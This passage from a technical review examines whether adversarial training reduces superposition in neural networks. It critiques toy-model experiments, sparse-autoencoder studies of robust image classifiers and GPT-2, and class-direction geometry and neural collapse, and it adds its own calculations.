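To test that explanation more directly, Elimadi built data in which some features are more fragile than others, multiplying a random 30 of the 100 features (called robust) by 6.0 and the other 70 (non-robust) by 0.2. The robust model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels. The standard model dropped none at sparsity levels 0.88 and 0.90, so the non-robust features' small size alone does not explain why the robust model dropped them.

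The match is perfect, which is unsurprising given the sizes of the features. The attack budget is 10% of the average input norm, and nearly all of that norm comes from the robust features. At a sparsity of 0.90, an input contains about three active robust features with values between 5.4 and 6, so the average norm is about 9.4 and the budget is about 0.94. Active non-robust features have values between 0.18 and 0.20, far below the budget.

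The budget is therefore nearly five times the largest non-robust value but only about 17% of the smallest active robust value. It is also almost twice the combined norm of the non-robust features active in a typical input, so a single perturbation could erase them all. If all 100 features had been multiplied by 0.2, the budget would have been about 0.06, too small to erase any of them. The non-robust features are fragile only because they appear alongside features 30 times their size (own calculations from the printed code).

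Elimadi argues that each non-robust feature the attacker flips adds to the loss, and that dropping the feature removes this penalty. But dropping a feature also adds error whenever the feature is present. Suppose a feature has its own dimension and no bias, its value is $x$, and the attacker shifts it by $\delta$. The squared error is $\delta^2$ if the model represents the feature and $x^2$ if it doesn't. Under attack, dropping the feature therefore reduces the error only if the attacker can shift it by more than its own value (own derivation). This is true of the 70 small features and false of the 30 large ones, so the argument works here, but it wouldn't work for a feature that an attacker can only weaken.

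The design also differs from the theory that inspired it. The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues are useful by definition, and in the model of Li and Li, standard training learns them first. In Elimadi's data, however, the 70 non-robust features make up only about 0.26% of the average squared input at a sparsity of 0.90. Ignoring them all produces a squared error of at most 0.25 per input, compared with an average squared input of about 98 (own calculation).

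An interference account predicts the same outcome. If 100 features of length one share 20 dimensions evenly and biases are zero, the worst attack on an empty input changes the outputs by a total squared error of at least 11. With 30 features, this minimum falls to about 1 (own calculation, using the bound from the theory section). A model that has to reduce interference would drop the least important features, which are the same 70. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training removes features that are both fragile and unimportant, but it doesn't show which property causes their removal.

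Repeating the experiment with 100 dimensions instead of 20 would separate the two explanations, because all the features could then be orthogonal. If the robust model still dropped the 70 small features, their fragility would be the cause. The rerun would have to keep the robust and non-robust sets fixed, because the printed function splits the features at random each time it is called.

It would also help to know how strongly the standard model represents the small, non-robust features it keeps. The robust features are 30 times larger, so for vectors of length one, an overlap of +1/30 with one active robust feature adds as much interference to a non-robust feature's output as that feature's own signal (own calculation). The standard model might therefore give many non-robust features short vectors that pass the cut-off of 0.01 but carry little usable information.

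### Are the remaining features antipodal?

Elimadi also examines how features are arranged, averaging the signed sum of cosines separately over kept and dropped features. In the robust models, the kept features cluster near −1, while the average for dropped features is higher, generally between 0 and 2. Elimadi interprets −1 as a sign of antipodal pairs and concludes that adversarial training keeps the features with the least harmful geometry.

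As the section on measurement showed, triangles and other balanced shapes also give −1, and the printed formula has $WW^\top$ in place of $W^\top W$. For evenly spread unit vectors, the off-diagonal entries of $WW^\top$ are all zero, so the formula would give 0 for antipodal pairs instead of −1 (own derivation). Elimadi's description in words adds up each column's overlaps, which suggests that the code used $W^\top W$ and the formula is a misprint.

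A more serious problem with the comparison to dropped features is that their directions may be little more than numerical residues. If the kept directions balance exactly and 70 dropped ones are random, the average signed sum is −1 for the kept features and about 0 for the dropped ones, give or take 0.3. An average of 2 requires a mean cosine of only 0.03 between the dropped features, so a slight common drift in the residues would be enough (own calculations). The reported contrast could therefore arise even if interference had no effect on which features the model dropped. To show that interference caused the model to drop them, one would have to measure the features earlier in training, while the model still represented them.

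Elimadi also reports the signed sums only for the robust models, so these sums can't show that adversarial training moved features towards opposite directions. Standard toy models also form antipodal pairs and other balanced shapes, so their sums might be close to −1 too.

The synthetic data with 70 small features are an unusually good test because the robust model always keeps exactly 30 features in 20 dimensions. Fifteen antipodal pairs would leave five dimensions empty. Ten pairs plus ten single features, each with its own dimension, would fill the space, but their average signed sum would be −0.67. Ten triangles, each in its own plane, would also fill it, with an average of exactly −1 (own calculations). If the average for these models is close to −1, triangles are a better guess than antipodal pairs.

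At a sparsity of 0.90, with features of length one and no biases, ten triangles also reconstruct clean versions of these inputs with about 15% less error than ten pairs plus ten single features. If active values were spread between 0 and 1, as in the original toy model, the pairs would have less error. The triangles are also slightly less sensitive to $L_2$ attacks, with a mean squared sensitivity of 1.5 compared with 1.67 (own calculations). Training may still have produced another solution, particularly since the models can adjust lengths and biases.

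Checking whether the pairs exist would require no new training if the weights are still available. The 30 kept features have 435 pairwise cosines. Fifteen antipodal pairs would give 15 values near −1, and ten triangles would give 30 values near −0.5. For the uniform data, the antipodal test from the section on measurement would show whether the pairs exist.

The experiment would have to be rerun to show that adversarial training causes the pairing. The rerun should compare the robust model with a standard model trained for the same number of steps on only the features that the robust model kept, using several random seeds for each. It should include both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, because the theory gives a reason to expect more pairs under $L_\infty$ attacks but not under the $L_2$ attacks used so far. The feature counts don't depend on the signed sums, so they remain valid even if the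 antipodal claim is wrong.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows that such a check can give a clear result. In one of its toy models, two suspected antipodal pairs had cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. An SAE trained on that model learned only one dictionary entry for each pair, which activated whenever one member was present and never for the other. If adversarial training did produce more antipodal pairs in larger networks, an SAE might find fewer features in a robust network even though the network had not lost any.

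## Robust image classifiers examined with sparse autoencoders

The measures used on toy models (features per dimension, feature dimensionality and the antipodal test) need the matrix $W$, whose columns are the feature directions. An image classifier has no such matrix, so researchers instead train an SAE on the classifier's activations and look for a property of the SAE that should change with superposition.

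Two studies have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to estimate superposition in adversarially trained image classifiers, and their results seem to contradict each other. Gorton and Lewis use the SAE's reconstruction error and the number of dictionary entries active on an input as proxies for superposition. Bereska and colleagues use effective features, a count based on how evenly the activation is spread over the dictionary. Both studies vary robustness and measure how the proxies change. Gorton and Lewis note that they can't run the reverse experiment because they know of no way to set the amount of superposition in a real network.

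### Reconstruction error in ImageNet classifiers

Gorton and Lewis took ResNet-18 classifiers from a public collection of adversarially trained models. The classifiers sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and were trained with $L_2$ perturbation budgets of 0 (standard training), 1, 3 and 5. An attacker who spreads a budget of 5 evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each pixel's red, green and blue values by about 3.3 on a scale of 0 to 255 (own calculation).

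They trained SAEs on the outputs of the network's four main stages, with eight dictionary entries per dimension. The main comparison uses TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on activations. Instead, they keep the $k$ largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero, so every activation vector gets a description of the same length. At $k = 8$, 16 and 32, the SAEs consistently had lower mean squared error on the more robust classifiers.

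The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of ResNet-50, a larger network than ResNet-18. The stages of ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, and Stevinson and colleagues also give 512 for its last layer. If only the reported widths are wrong, the largest dictionary had 4,096 entries, not 16,384. If the networks were ResNet-50s, the finding applies to that architecture instead. The comparison between budgets is still valid in either case, provided that all the networks had the same architecture.

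Gorton and Lewis give three reasons for treating a lower error as a sign of less superposition. A network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, and more of them are active on any one input. Its feature directions are also more crowded, so the SAE must either activate features that are absent or miss weak ones that are present. These reasons involve both the number of features and their overlap, so even if we accept them, a lower error can't show which of the two has fallen.

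The one alternative they see to their conclusion is that some other change in the network lowers the error, and they had no hypothesis for what that could be. They add in a footnote that the result should count in favor of their hypothesis, which predicted it, even if someone later finds another explanation. That is fair, but the fragile-feature account from the theory section predicts the same result, since a network that drops non-robust features also leaves the SAE less to describe.

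### Concentrated activations also lower the error

The error could also be lower because a few features account for more of each activation. Suppose that a typical activation vector in both a standard and a robust network is the sum of the same four perpendicular features and has a squared length of 4. Each feature contributes 1 in the standard network, while the contributions in the robust network are 2.5, 1.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ that has learned all four directions perfectly misses a squared length of 2 in the standard network and 0.2 in the robust one. The error is a tenth as large in the robust network, even though the features don't overlap in either network (own calculation).

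Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations of each network before training the SAEs, which removes differences in overall scale but not this effect, because features need not line up with channels. The four directions in the example can always be rotated so that each of four channels has a variance of exactly 1. Similarly, if two channels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the direction halfway between them has variance 1.9 and the direction perpendicular to it has variance 0.1.

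Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how large the distortion can get. They trained TopK SAEs on ten language models in which a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance of the activations. The SAEs reproduce that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error lies outside it. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

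$$\text{unexplained share of all variance} \approx (1 - w_1) \times \text{unexplained share of the rest}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the leading direction unexplained. A milder case is more relevant to image classifiers. If the SAEs for two networks reconstruct the leading direction perfectly but miss 30% of the remaining variance, the total error is 15% in a network where that direction holds half the variance and 6% in one where it holds 80% (own calculation), even though the second network is no easier to decompose.

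ResNet activations may be less lopsided than those of language models, and Gorton and Lewis don't report how the activation variance is distributed. The only study that measured both quantities in matched networks used a language model. Elimadi had named SAE experiments on real networks as the natural next step in the August preprint on toy models. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) in two versions, one standard and one adversarial, with the attack perturbing the vectors that represent the input words. At equal dictionary size and sparsity, the SAE error was 2.65% lower in the robust model, and the ranges over three SAE seeds did not overlap.

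The variance of the robust GPT-2 was also more concentrated. Elimadi treats this as independent confirmation that the representation became simpler, because the measurement needs no SAE. But it is equally a reason to doubt that the lower SAE error has anything to do with superposition, because across the seven versions of GPT-2 in the study, the error was generally lower where fewer directions held most of the variance. The error's correlation is 0.94 with the participation ratio, an effective count of those directions, and −0.67 with Elimadi's other measure, how steeply the variance declines from one direction to the next (own calculations).

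Two controls would help with the ImageNet result. Delisle and Tan remove the leading direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards, which lets them report the error on everything else. A stricter control would be to train identical SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as each network's activations. These vectors contain no sparse features that could overlap. If the error were still lower for vectors matched to more robust networks, the spread of variance would be enough to explain the finding.

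### More active features under attack

If attacks work by exploiting overlap between features, an attacked image should activate many features unrelated to its content. Gorton and Lewis tested this by counting the active dictionary entries on 100,000 images per condition. The counts must come from the SAEs they trained with a penalty on activations, because a TopK SAE has a fixed number of active entries.

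| Part of the network | Clean images | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Under PGD the increase grows from 12% in the first convolution to 179% in the last stage, which fits the idea that false activations build up from layer to layer. Under FGSM the increase falls from 28% at the start to 2% at the end.

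The paper has a correction dated 15 September 2025 for a bug in the plotting code that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images in the figure showing these results. The text still describes the FGSM increases as staying at a similar level through the third stage, but the printed counts, which are safer to rely on, fall from 29% in the first stage to 10% in the second and 3% in the third.

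The main difficulty is that the SAEs learned from ordinary images. An attacked image can produce an activation vector unlike any in the training data, and an SAE may need many entries to describe it, whether or not the network uses features in that combination. The number of active entries is also sensitive to the size of a perturbation, even one in a random direction that contains no features. A rough calculation illustrates this for a dictionary of 4,096 entries whose directions are spread like random ones in 512 dimensions, where an entry becomes active when its input exceeds a fixed threshold. If the perturbation's length puts the threshold two standard deviations above the mean input, about 93 entries become active. A perturbation twice as long activates about 650 (own calculation).

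PGD takes many steps to raise the classifier's loss, so it may change the last stage's activations more than FGSM does. The paper doesn't report how far either attack moves the activations or how often each one succeeds. If FGSM also fools the classifier on most images, the figure of 128 is a problem for the interference account, because it would mean the classifier can give wrong answers with hardly any extra features in the last stage.

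A useful baseline would be a random change to the activations, equal in length to the change the attack causes. If PGD activated far more entries than this baseline, that would be evidence that attacks target overlapping features. Repeating the count in robust classifiers would also be useful. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, attacked inputs activated about as few features as clean ones once the model was robust, and the same pattern in ImageNet classifiers would be harder to attribute to unfamiliar inputs.

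### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues start from how the SAE's activation is divided among its dictionary entries. If $z_i(s)$ is the activation of entry $i$ on sample $s$, the share of entry $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s z_i(s)}{\sum_j \sum_s z_j(s)}.$$

The entropy of these shares measures how evenly they are spread, and its exponential turns the result back into a count:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

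With $D$ equal shares, the entropy is $\ln D$ and $F = D$, so four entries with equal shares count as 4 effective features. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is $0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94$ and $F$ is about 2.6. Rare and weak entries add little, so no cut-off is needed to separate real features from negligible ones. In convolutional networks, each position in the image is a separate sample, so an edge detector that fires in fifty places does not count fifty times.

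The study measures superposition as $F/n$ and defines it as present when this ratio exceeds 1. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This interpretation is too strong, because four features with the uneven shares above, stored in three dimensions, give $F/n = 0.85$ (own calculation) but still interfere, since four directions in three dimensions can't all be perpendicular. The paper recommends comparing values between networks rather than taking them as literal counts.

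To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into 5 dimensions, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. They computed reference values from the known weights, then trained SAEs with 40 entries on the activations alone. The SAE-based values correlated with the reference at $r = 0.94$. Applying the squared Frobenius norm to the SAE weights failed, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the reference ran from 1 to 4.

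This correlation also comes from varying sparsity, so it mainly supports using $F$ to rank networks by how many features they represent. None of the 100 models was adversarially trained, and the test did not include models that represent the same number of features in different arrangements.

$F$ can change without any change in the network, because it also depends on how much the SAE splits features and how evenly it uses its entries. If the SAE splits every feature into two equally used entries, $F$ doubles. The amount of splitting depends on the penalty on activations. In small networks trained on a parity task, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty was 0.1 or 1, but kept growing over the whole range tested when the penalty was 0.01. In the example of the four perpendicular features, changing from equal to unequal contributions lowers $F$ from 4 to 3.2 (own calculation).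 Both proxies would then indicate less superposition, even though the network has none in either case.

### Abundance and scarcity

Bereska and colleagues reasoned that if superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. They trained networks with PGD on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks ranged from a single hidden layer of 8 units to a ResNet-18 at twice its normal width, and the number of classes ranged from 2 to 10. They trained an SAE for each layer on 10,000 test samples, with four dictionary entries per dimension, and measured $F$ on clean inputs and on inputs attacked with the same budget as in training.

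Adversarial training raised $F$ to as much as twice its value in the standard network in two-class tasks, but lowered it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks, mostly in early layers. With three classes, $F$ often rose under mild adversarial training and fell under stronger training. Single-layer networks with 8 units or filters lost effective features on every task, while the widest ones (512 units or 64 filters) gained them even with ten classes. In the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in the first layers, stayed about level in the middle and rose up to fourfold in the last two stages. The increase in the last two stages disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width.

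Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes, abundance and scarcity. A network has room for additional "defensive" features when the task is easy for it, but has to prune features when the task is hard or the network is small.

For the statistics, they fitted a line to $F$ against the training budget $\varepsilon$ and divided its slope by the value of $F$ in the standard network. A slope of −2 means that $F$ falls by 60% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They then tested how this slope depends on the task and on the network:

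| What changes | Change in the slope | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity, per step from 2 to 3, 5 and 10 classes | −0.745 ± 0.122 | z = −6.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST in place of MNIST | −1.467 ± 0.156 | t(7) = −2.405, p = 0.047 |
| Capacity of single-layer networks, log scale | +0.220 ± 0.037 | z = 5.90 |
| Width of ResNet-18, per unit of log width | +31.0 ± 2.0 | t(2) = 15.7, p = 0.004 |

Three steps up in complexity lower the slope by about 2.2. At a budget of 0.3, the two-class and ten-class tasks therefore differ by two thirds of the original feature count (own calculation), which is a large effect. The direction of the effect is the study's most secure result because it recurs across datasets and kinds of network.

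Parts of the evidence are weaker than the p-values suggest. The experiments use three seeds, and the ResNet-18 trend is a line fitted to four widths, which leaves two degrees of freedom. Each fit also pools clean and attacked measurements of the same networks, which are not independent. The printed uncertainty for Fashion-MNIST doesn't match its test, because 1.467 divided by 0.156 is 9.4, not 2.4. The complexity trend was clearer in convolutional networks (p below 0.02) than in fully connected ones (p around 0.09), and the researchers don't know why. Some fully connected networks even had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

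The ResNet-18 slopes can't be based on the listed budgets. At double width the slope approaches 80, which at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ would mean 25 times as many effective features, whereas the largest reported increase is fourfold. The CIFAR-10 attack also takes only ten steps of 2/255, so it can't change any input value by more than 0.08, and the smallest non-zero budget listed is 0.1. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a slope of 80 would mean a 3.5-fold increase, which is consistent with the reported maximum (own calculations). The CIFAR-10 networks were therefore probably trained at smaller budgets, and the slope of 31 isn't comparable with those of the small networks.

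In ResNet-18, averaging over layers favours abundance because Bereska and colleagues weight each layer by its number of parameters. The last stage holds about three quarters of the parameters and the first stage little more than 1% (own calculation). A network that loses half its effective features in the early layers and gains many in the late ones therefore counts as expanding. The layer-by-layer results are more informative than the average for judging the claim that robust networks represent more features.

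SAE training may also introduce an artefact. The penalty coefficient on activations was 0.1 for every network, and the paper lists no rescaling of the activations. If adversarial training doubles the size of a layer's activations, the squared error becomes four times as large but the penalty term only twice as large. This is equivalent to training the SAE on the original activations with a coefficient of 0.05 (own derivation). A weaker penalty lets more entries become active, which can raise $F$. It is easy to check whether the late layers of wide robust networks have larger activations, and standardising the activations, as Gorton and Lewis did, would show whether their scale affects $F$.

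### Whether the two studies conflict

Bereska and colleagues present their result as contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, while Gorton and Lewis present theirs as supporting it. The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, up to 10 classes |
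| Networks | ResNet-18 at four training budgets | One-layer networks up to ResNet-18, many widths |
| SAE | TopK, 8 entries per dimension, standardised activations | Penalty on activations, 4 entries per dimension |
| Proxy | Error with a fixed number of active entries | Evenness of activation over the whole dictionary |
| Result in robust networks | Lower error | More or fewer effective features, depending on task and width |

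The difference in tasks alone could account for the different results. A ResNet-18 that must distinguish 1,000 classes of photographs is short of capacity, so by Bereska and colleagues' reasoning it belongs in the scarcity regime, where the number of effective features decreases. Nobody has measured $F$ in the ImageNet classifiers, but the SAEs that Gorton and Lewis trained on these classifiers, using an activation penalty, contain everything needed to compute it.

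The two proxies could move in opposite directions even if both were applied to the same network. Suppose that every activation vector of a standard network combines four perpendicular features of equal strength, while a robust network has eight such features, with only two active at a time and all active equally often. With $k = 2$ and perfect dictionaries, a TopK SAE misses half the squared length in the standard network and nothing in the robust one, while $F$ rises from 4 to 8 (own calculation). Gorton and Lewis would conclude that superposition had decreased, and Bereska and colleagues that it had increased, although neither network has any superposition if its activation space has eight or more dimensions.

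The error depends mainly on how many features one input needs, whereas $F$ depends on how many the network uses over the whole dataset. A robust network could plausibly have more features overall and fewer per image. In GPT-2 the two quantities moved together. The SAEs averaged 32 active entries per word in both versions, but across 1,000 sentences in which the model has to choose between two names, the robust version used 1,196 different entries at the relevant words and the standard version used 1,612. Elimadi found that the robust version used fewer with all three SAE seeds.

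It is also unclear how often the abundance results involve superposition, because Bereska and colleagues report the adversarial experiments as ratios to the standard network. For example, if the effective features in a layer of 512 units rose from 50 to 100, the ratio would show a doubling, but $F/n$ would rise only from about 0.1 to 0.2, far below their threshold of 1 for superposition. Such an increase would not be evidence against the interference account, which predicts that adversarial training reduces overlap only where features already overlap. The values of $F/n$ for each layer would show which increases count against that account.

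### Neither proxy measures an angle

$F$ is computed only from activations, and the reconstruction error depends on the dictionary directions only through how well they rebuild the input, so neither can be used to identify how features are arranged. In the earlier example, four features in a plane form either two antipodal pairs or four directions 45 degrees apart. If one feature is active at a time, all equally often and equally strongly, and the SAE has learned the four directions, then in both arrangements the error at $k = 1$ is zero, $F$ is 4 and $F/n$ is 2 (own calculation). Whether adversarial training produces antipodal pairs in image classifiers therefore remains untested, and so does the claim that the surviving features overlap less.

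One could get the missing information by applying the cosine measures and the antipodal test from the section on measurement directly to the directions $d_i$ in an SAE's dictionary. Neither image study reports the angles between these directions, and neither does Elimadi's study of GPT-2, although its three SAEs for each of two matched networks would suit the purpose.

Such a comparison would have to account for SAE directions being only partly reproducible. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, between 44% and 68% of dictionary entries had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in a second SAE trained on the same activations from another random start. The entries that mattered most to the model's output were often the least reproducible, because each SAE built the dominant direction out of a different set of entries. More generally, Shi and colleagues note that accurate reconstruction can't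 determine which of several sets of features is correct when they all explain the same data. The problem is worst where directions overlap strongly, since several sparse combinations can then produce the same activation vector, as *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) points out. Estimates of overlap are therefore least reliable in the networks whose directions overlap most.

An opposite pair of SAE entries may not represent two sparse features that share a dimension. SAE activations are never negative, so an SAE needs two opposite entries to describe one property that varies in both directions around its average. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found such pairs in SAEs for the Gemma language models, with both entries active on a large share of inputs and aligned with the dominant direction. These pairs would pass the antipodal test, but checking that each entry is inactive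 on most inputs would exclude the obvious cases. The test can also miss real antipodal pairs, as in the toy model where an SAE learned an entry for only one feature in each pair.

Finding out which features a robust network keeps requires matching features between networks. Bereska and colleagues propose doing this with crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two networks at once. A crosscoder has one shared list of feature activations, and each feature has a separate direction in each network. They hope to learn whether robust networks add defensive variants of existing features or replace vulnerable features with others. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the method has a built-in bias against features that only one network has. On synthetic data with known features, crosscoders consistently learned such features later than shared ones. A crosscoder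 could therefore miss features that adversarial training adds or removes.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), a crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two language models had a cosine near zero. The paper interprets this as a sign that the method overestimates how much the models share. But a low cosine between separately trained networks means little, because only the angles within each network are comparable. One could compare those angles for the shared features using the matched correlation that Stevinson and colleagues applied to class directions. Training several crosscoders per pair of networks would show how much the result depends on the dictionary.

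## Class directions in image classifiers

The last layer of an image classifier is one place in a real network where researchers can read feature directions straight from the weights. For each class $c$, the layer computes a score from the final activation vector $h$,

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

so $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads evidence for that class. Every direction comes with a label, which removes the need to discover features with an SAE or to match them between networks. However, these directions cover only the classes. They leave out fur, wheels and the other properties from which the network infers the class.

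The cosines between class directions can also change without affecting a classifier's predictions. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector $u$ to every class direction shifts every score by $u \cdot h$ and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If ten unit vectors all have cosines of −0.11 with each other, adding a perpendicular unit vector to each raises every cosine to 0.44. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, tends to remove such a shared part, which adds length without improving the predictions. The class directions then sum to zero, and if they also have equal lengths, their signed sums are exactly −1. The value that Elimadi interprets as a sign of antipodal pairs would therefore appear in any such classifier, robust or not (own derivations).

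### Ten classes in a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether their account of attacks on the small synthetic classifier also holds for image classifiers. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and inserted a linear layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the class scores. With five random seeds per width, the mean absolute cosine between class directions fell from 0.61 in two dimensions to 0.12 in ten. They found similar values with two other architectures, ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, and on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

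As the section on measurement noted, ten evenly spaced directions in a plane also score 0.61, so much of this drop follows from the width alone. These directions form a regular decagon and lie 36 degrees apart. Each has cosines of ±0.81 with four others, ±0.31 with another four and −1 with the one opposite, which gives

$$\frac{4 \times 0.809 + 4 \times 0.309 + 1}{9} = 0.61.$$

Ten dimensions are enough for ten class directions to form a regular simplex, in which every pair has the same cosine, the most negative value that all pairs can share. For $m$ directions this cosine is $-1/(m-1)$, or −0.11 for ten classes.

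| Dimensions | Measured in the four ten-class experiments | Evenly spread directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.61 (decagon) | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.43–0.47 | 0.47 (square antiprism plus two poles) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.18–0.26 | 0.11 (five antipodal pairs) | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.11 (simplex) | 0.26 |

(The last two columns are own calculations.)

In two and three dimensions, the matched correlation between cosine matrices distinguishes trained directions from random ones, but the average hardly does. Between vision transformers trained from different seeds, this correlation was 0.99 in two dimensions and 0.80 in ten, so the networks placed the same classes close together, such as cats and dogs.

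In the five-dimensional networks, the class directions overlap about twice as much as necessary. Ten classes fit into five dimensions as five antipodal pairs, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.11, but none of the four experiments came close to that value. At least in these classifiers, standard training did not produce the antipodal pairs that it readily produces in the ReLU toy model.

Width explains the overlap between class directions even less when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the vision transformers had a mean absolute cosine of 0.06. This is closer to the 0.08 of random directions than to the 0.01 of a simplex in 100 dimensions. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes in 200 dimensions, the mean was also 0.06, about the same as for random directions, but the correlation between seeds was 0.99 (own calculations of the baselines). These networks had enough dimensions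 to separate the classes, but their class directions still overlapped in a consistent pattern.

Stevinson and colleagues think the pattern reflects which classes a network confuses. They also took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million other images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. It classified almost perfectly, and its class directions were roughly evenly spaced, but their order varied from seed to seed.

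### Overlap and the form of attacks

The optimal-attack formula from the theory section implies that an attack that moves an image from class $s$ to class $t$ should also change the score of every other class $c$, in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. In one example, a perturbation that made the network mistake a truck for a car also raised the ship score and lowered the horse score.

To test this, Stevinson and colleagues used the gradients of the class scores to estimate how much each successful PGD perturbation changed each score. They then correlated these changes with the predicted values, leaving out the source and target classes because any successful attack must raise the target's score relative to the source's. With a budget of 2/255, the average correlation over the remaining eight classes was 0.89 in two dimensions, 0.81 in three, 0.59 in five and 0.16 in ten.

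Zero is too low a baseline for the first of these figures. The scores are linear in the narrow layer, so the measured change for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot \Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the estimated change in that layer's activation. In a plane with evenly spaced classes, the correlation would average roughly 0.6 even if $\Delta h$ pointed in a random direction that favoured $t$ over $s$. In an exact simplex, $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ is zero for every remaining class, so only small irregularities are left to correlate (own derivations). One would therefore expect the correlation to fall sharply as the layer widens, even if attackers used the same strategy throughout.

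Ordinary regularisation can raise the correlation much as an inserted narrow layer does. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional final activations and increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### How many attacks succeed

If class overlap were the main weakness of these networks, widening the layer should make them harder to fool. It hardly did.

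| Dimensions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 15% |

The attack was PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, and the corruptions included blur, noise and weather effects. The networks with the most overlap lost the smallest share of their correct answers (last column, own calculation), which makes the result look worse for the interference account. In the synthetic classifier, by contrast, accuracy under attack fell steeply as more classes shared each dimension.

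Stevinson and colleagues interpret the table as evidence against the idea that narrow layers make a network fragile simply by reducing its capacity. If reduced capacity were the cause, they argue, accuracy under attack should fall together with accuracy on corrupted images. Only accuracy on corrupted images follows clean accuracy, so they consider the results consistent with "a targeted geometric mechanism".

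That argument is evidence against the capacity explanation, but it doesn't show that class overlap is the mechanism. Removing most of the overlap left the networks almost as vulnerable, so something else must be enough to fool the wide ones. It could be overlap in earlier layers, or non-robust features like those Ilyas and colleagues describe. Overlap in the last layer helps predict what a successful attack looks like, but in these networks it doesn't predict how many attacks succeed.

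The budget may also be too large to reveal a difference. If nearly every image has an adversarial example well within 2/255, two networks can get the same score even if one needs perturbations twice as large as the other. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each image would be more informative.

None of these networks was adversarially trained. The best evidence on how adversarial training affects class directions comes from research on the final stage of ordinary training.

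### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training set. The final activations then settled into a simple arrangement, called neural collapse:

- Activations for images of the same class converge to their class mean.
- After subtracting the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and form a simplex, with cosines of $-1/(m-1)$.
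- The class directions $w_c$ line up with these centred class means.
- The network's answer is the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

With two classes, the cosine between the class directions is −1, meaning they are opposite. With ten classes it is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees, and with 100 classes the directions are almost perpendicular. Training therefore ordinarily produces opposite directions at the last layer of a two-class network, so they are not evidence of robustness.

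A simplex of $m$ directions needs at least $m-1$ dimensions. For narrower layers, *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) proposes that training maximises the smallest distance between any one class direction and the set of all weighted averages of the others. In a plane, the directions would then form a regular polygon. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) reports a result that fits this proposal: a network with two final dimensions learned nearly equally spaced directions for the ten handwritten digits.

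*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) solves the case of $n+2$ to $2n$ classes in $n$ dimensions. The best arrangements are exactly those in which no two directions have a positive cosine. With $2n$ classes, the only such arrangement is $n$ antipodal pairs, which is why the table above lists five pairs for ten classes in five dimensions.

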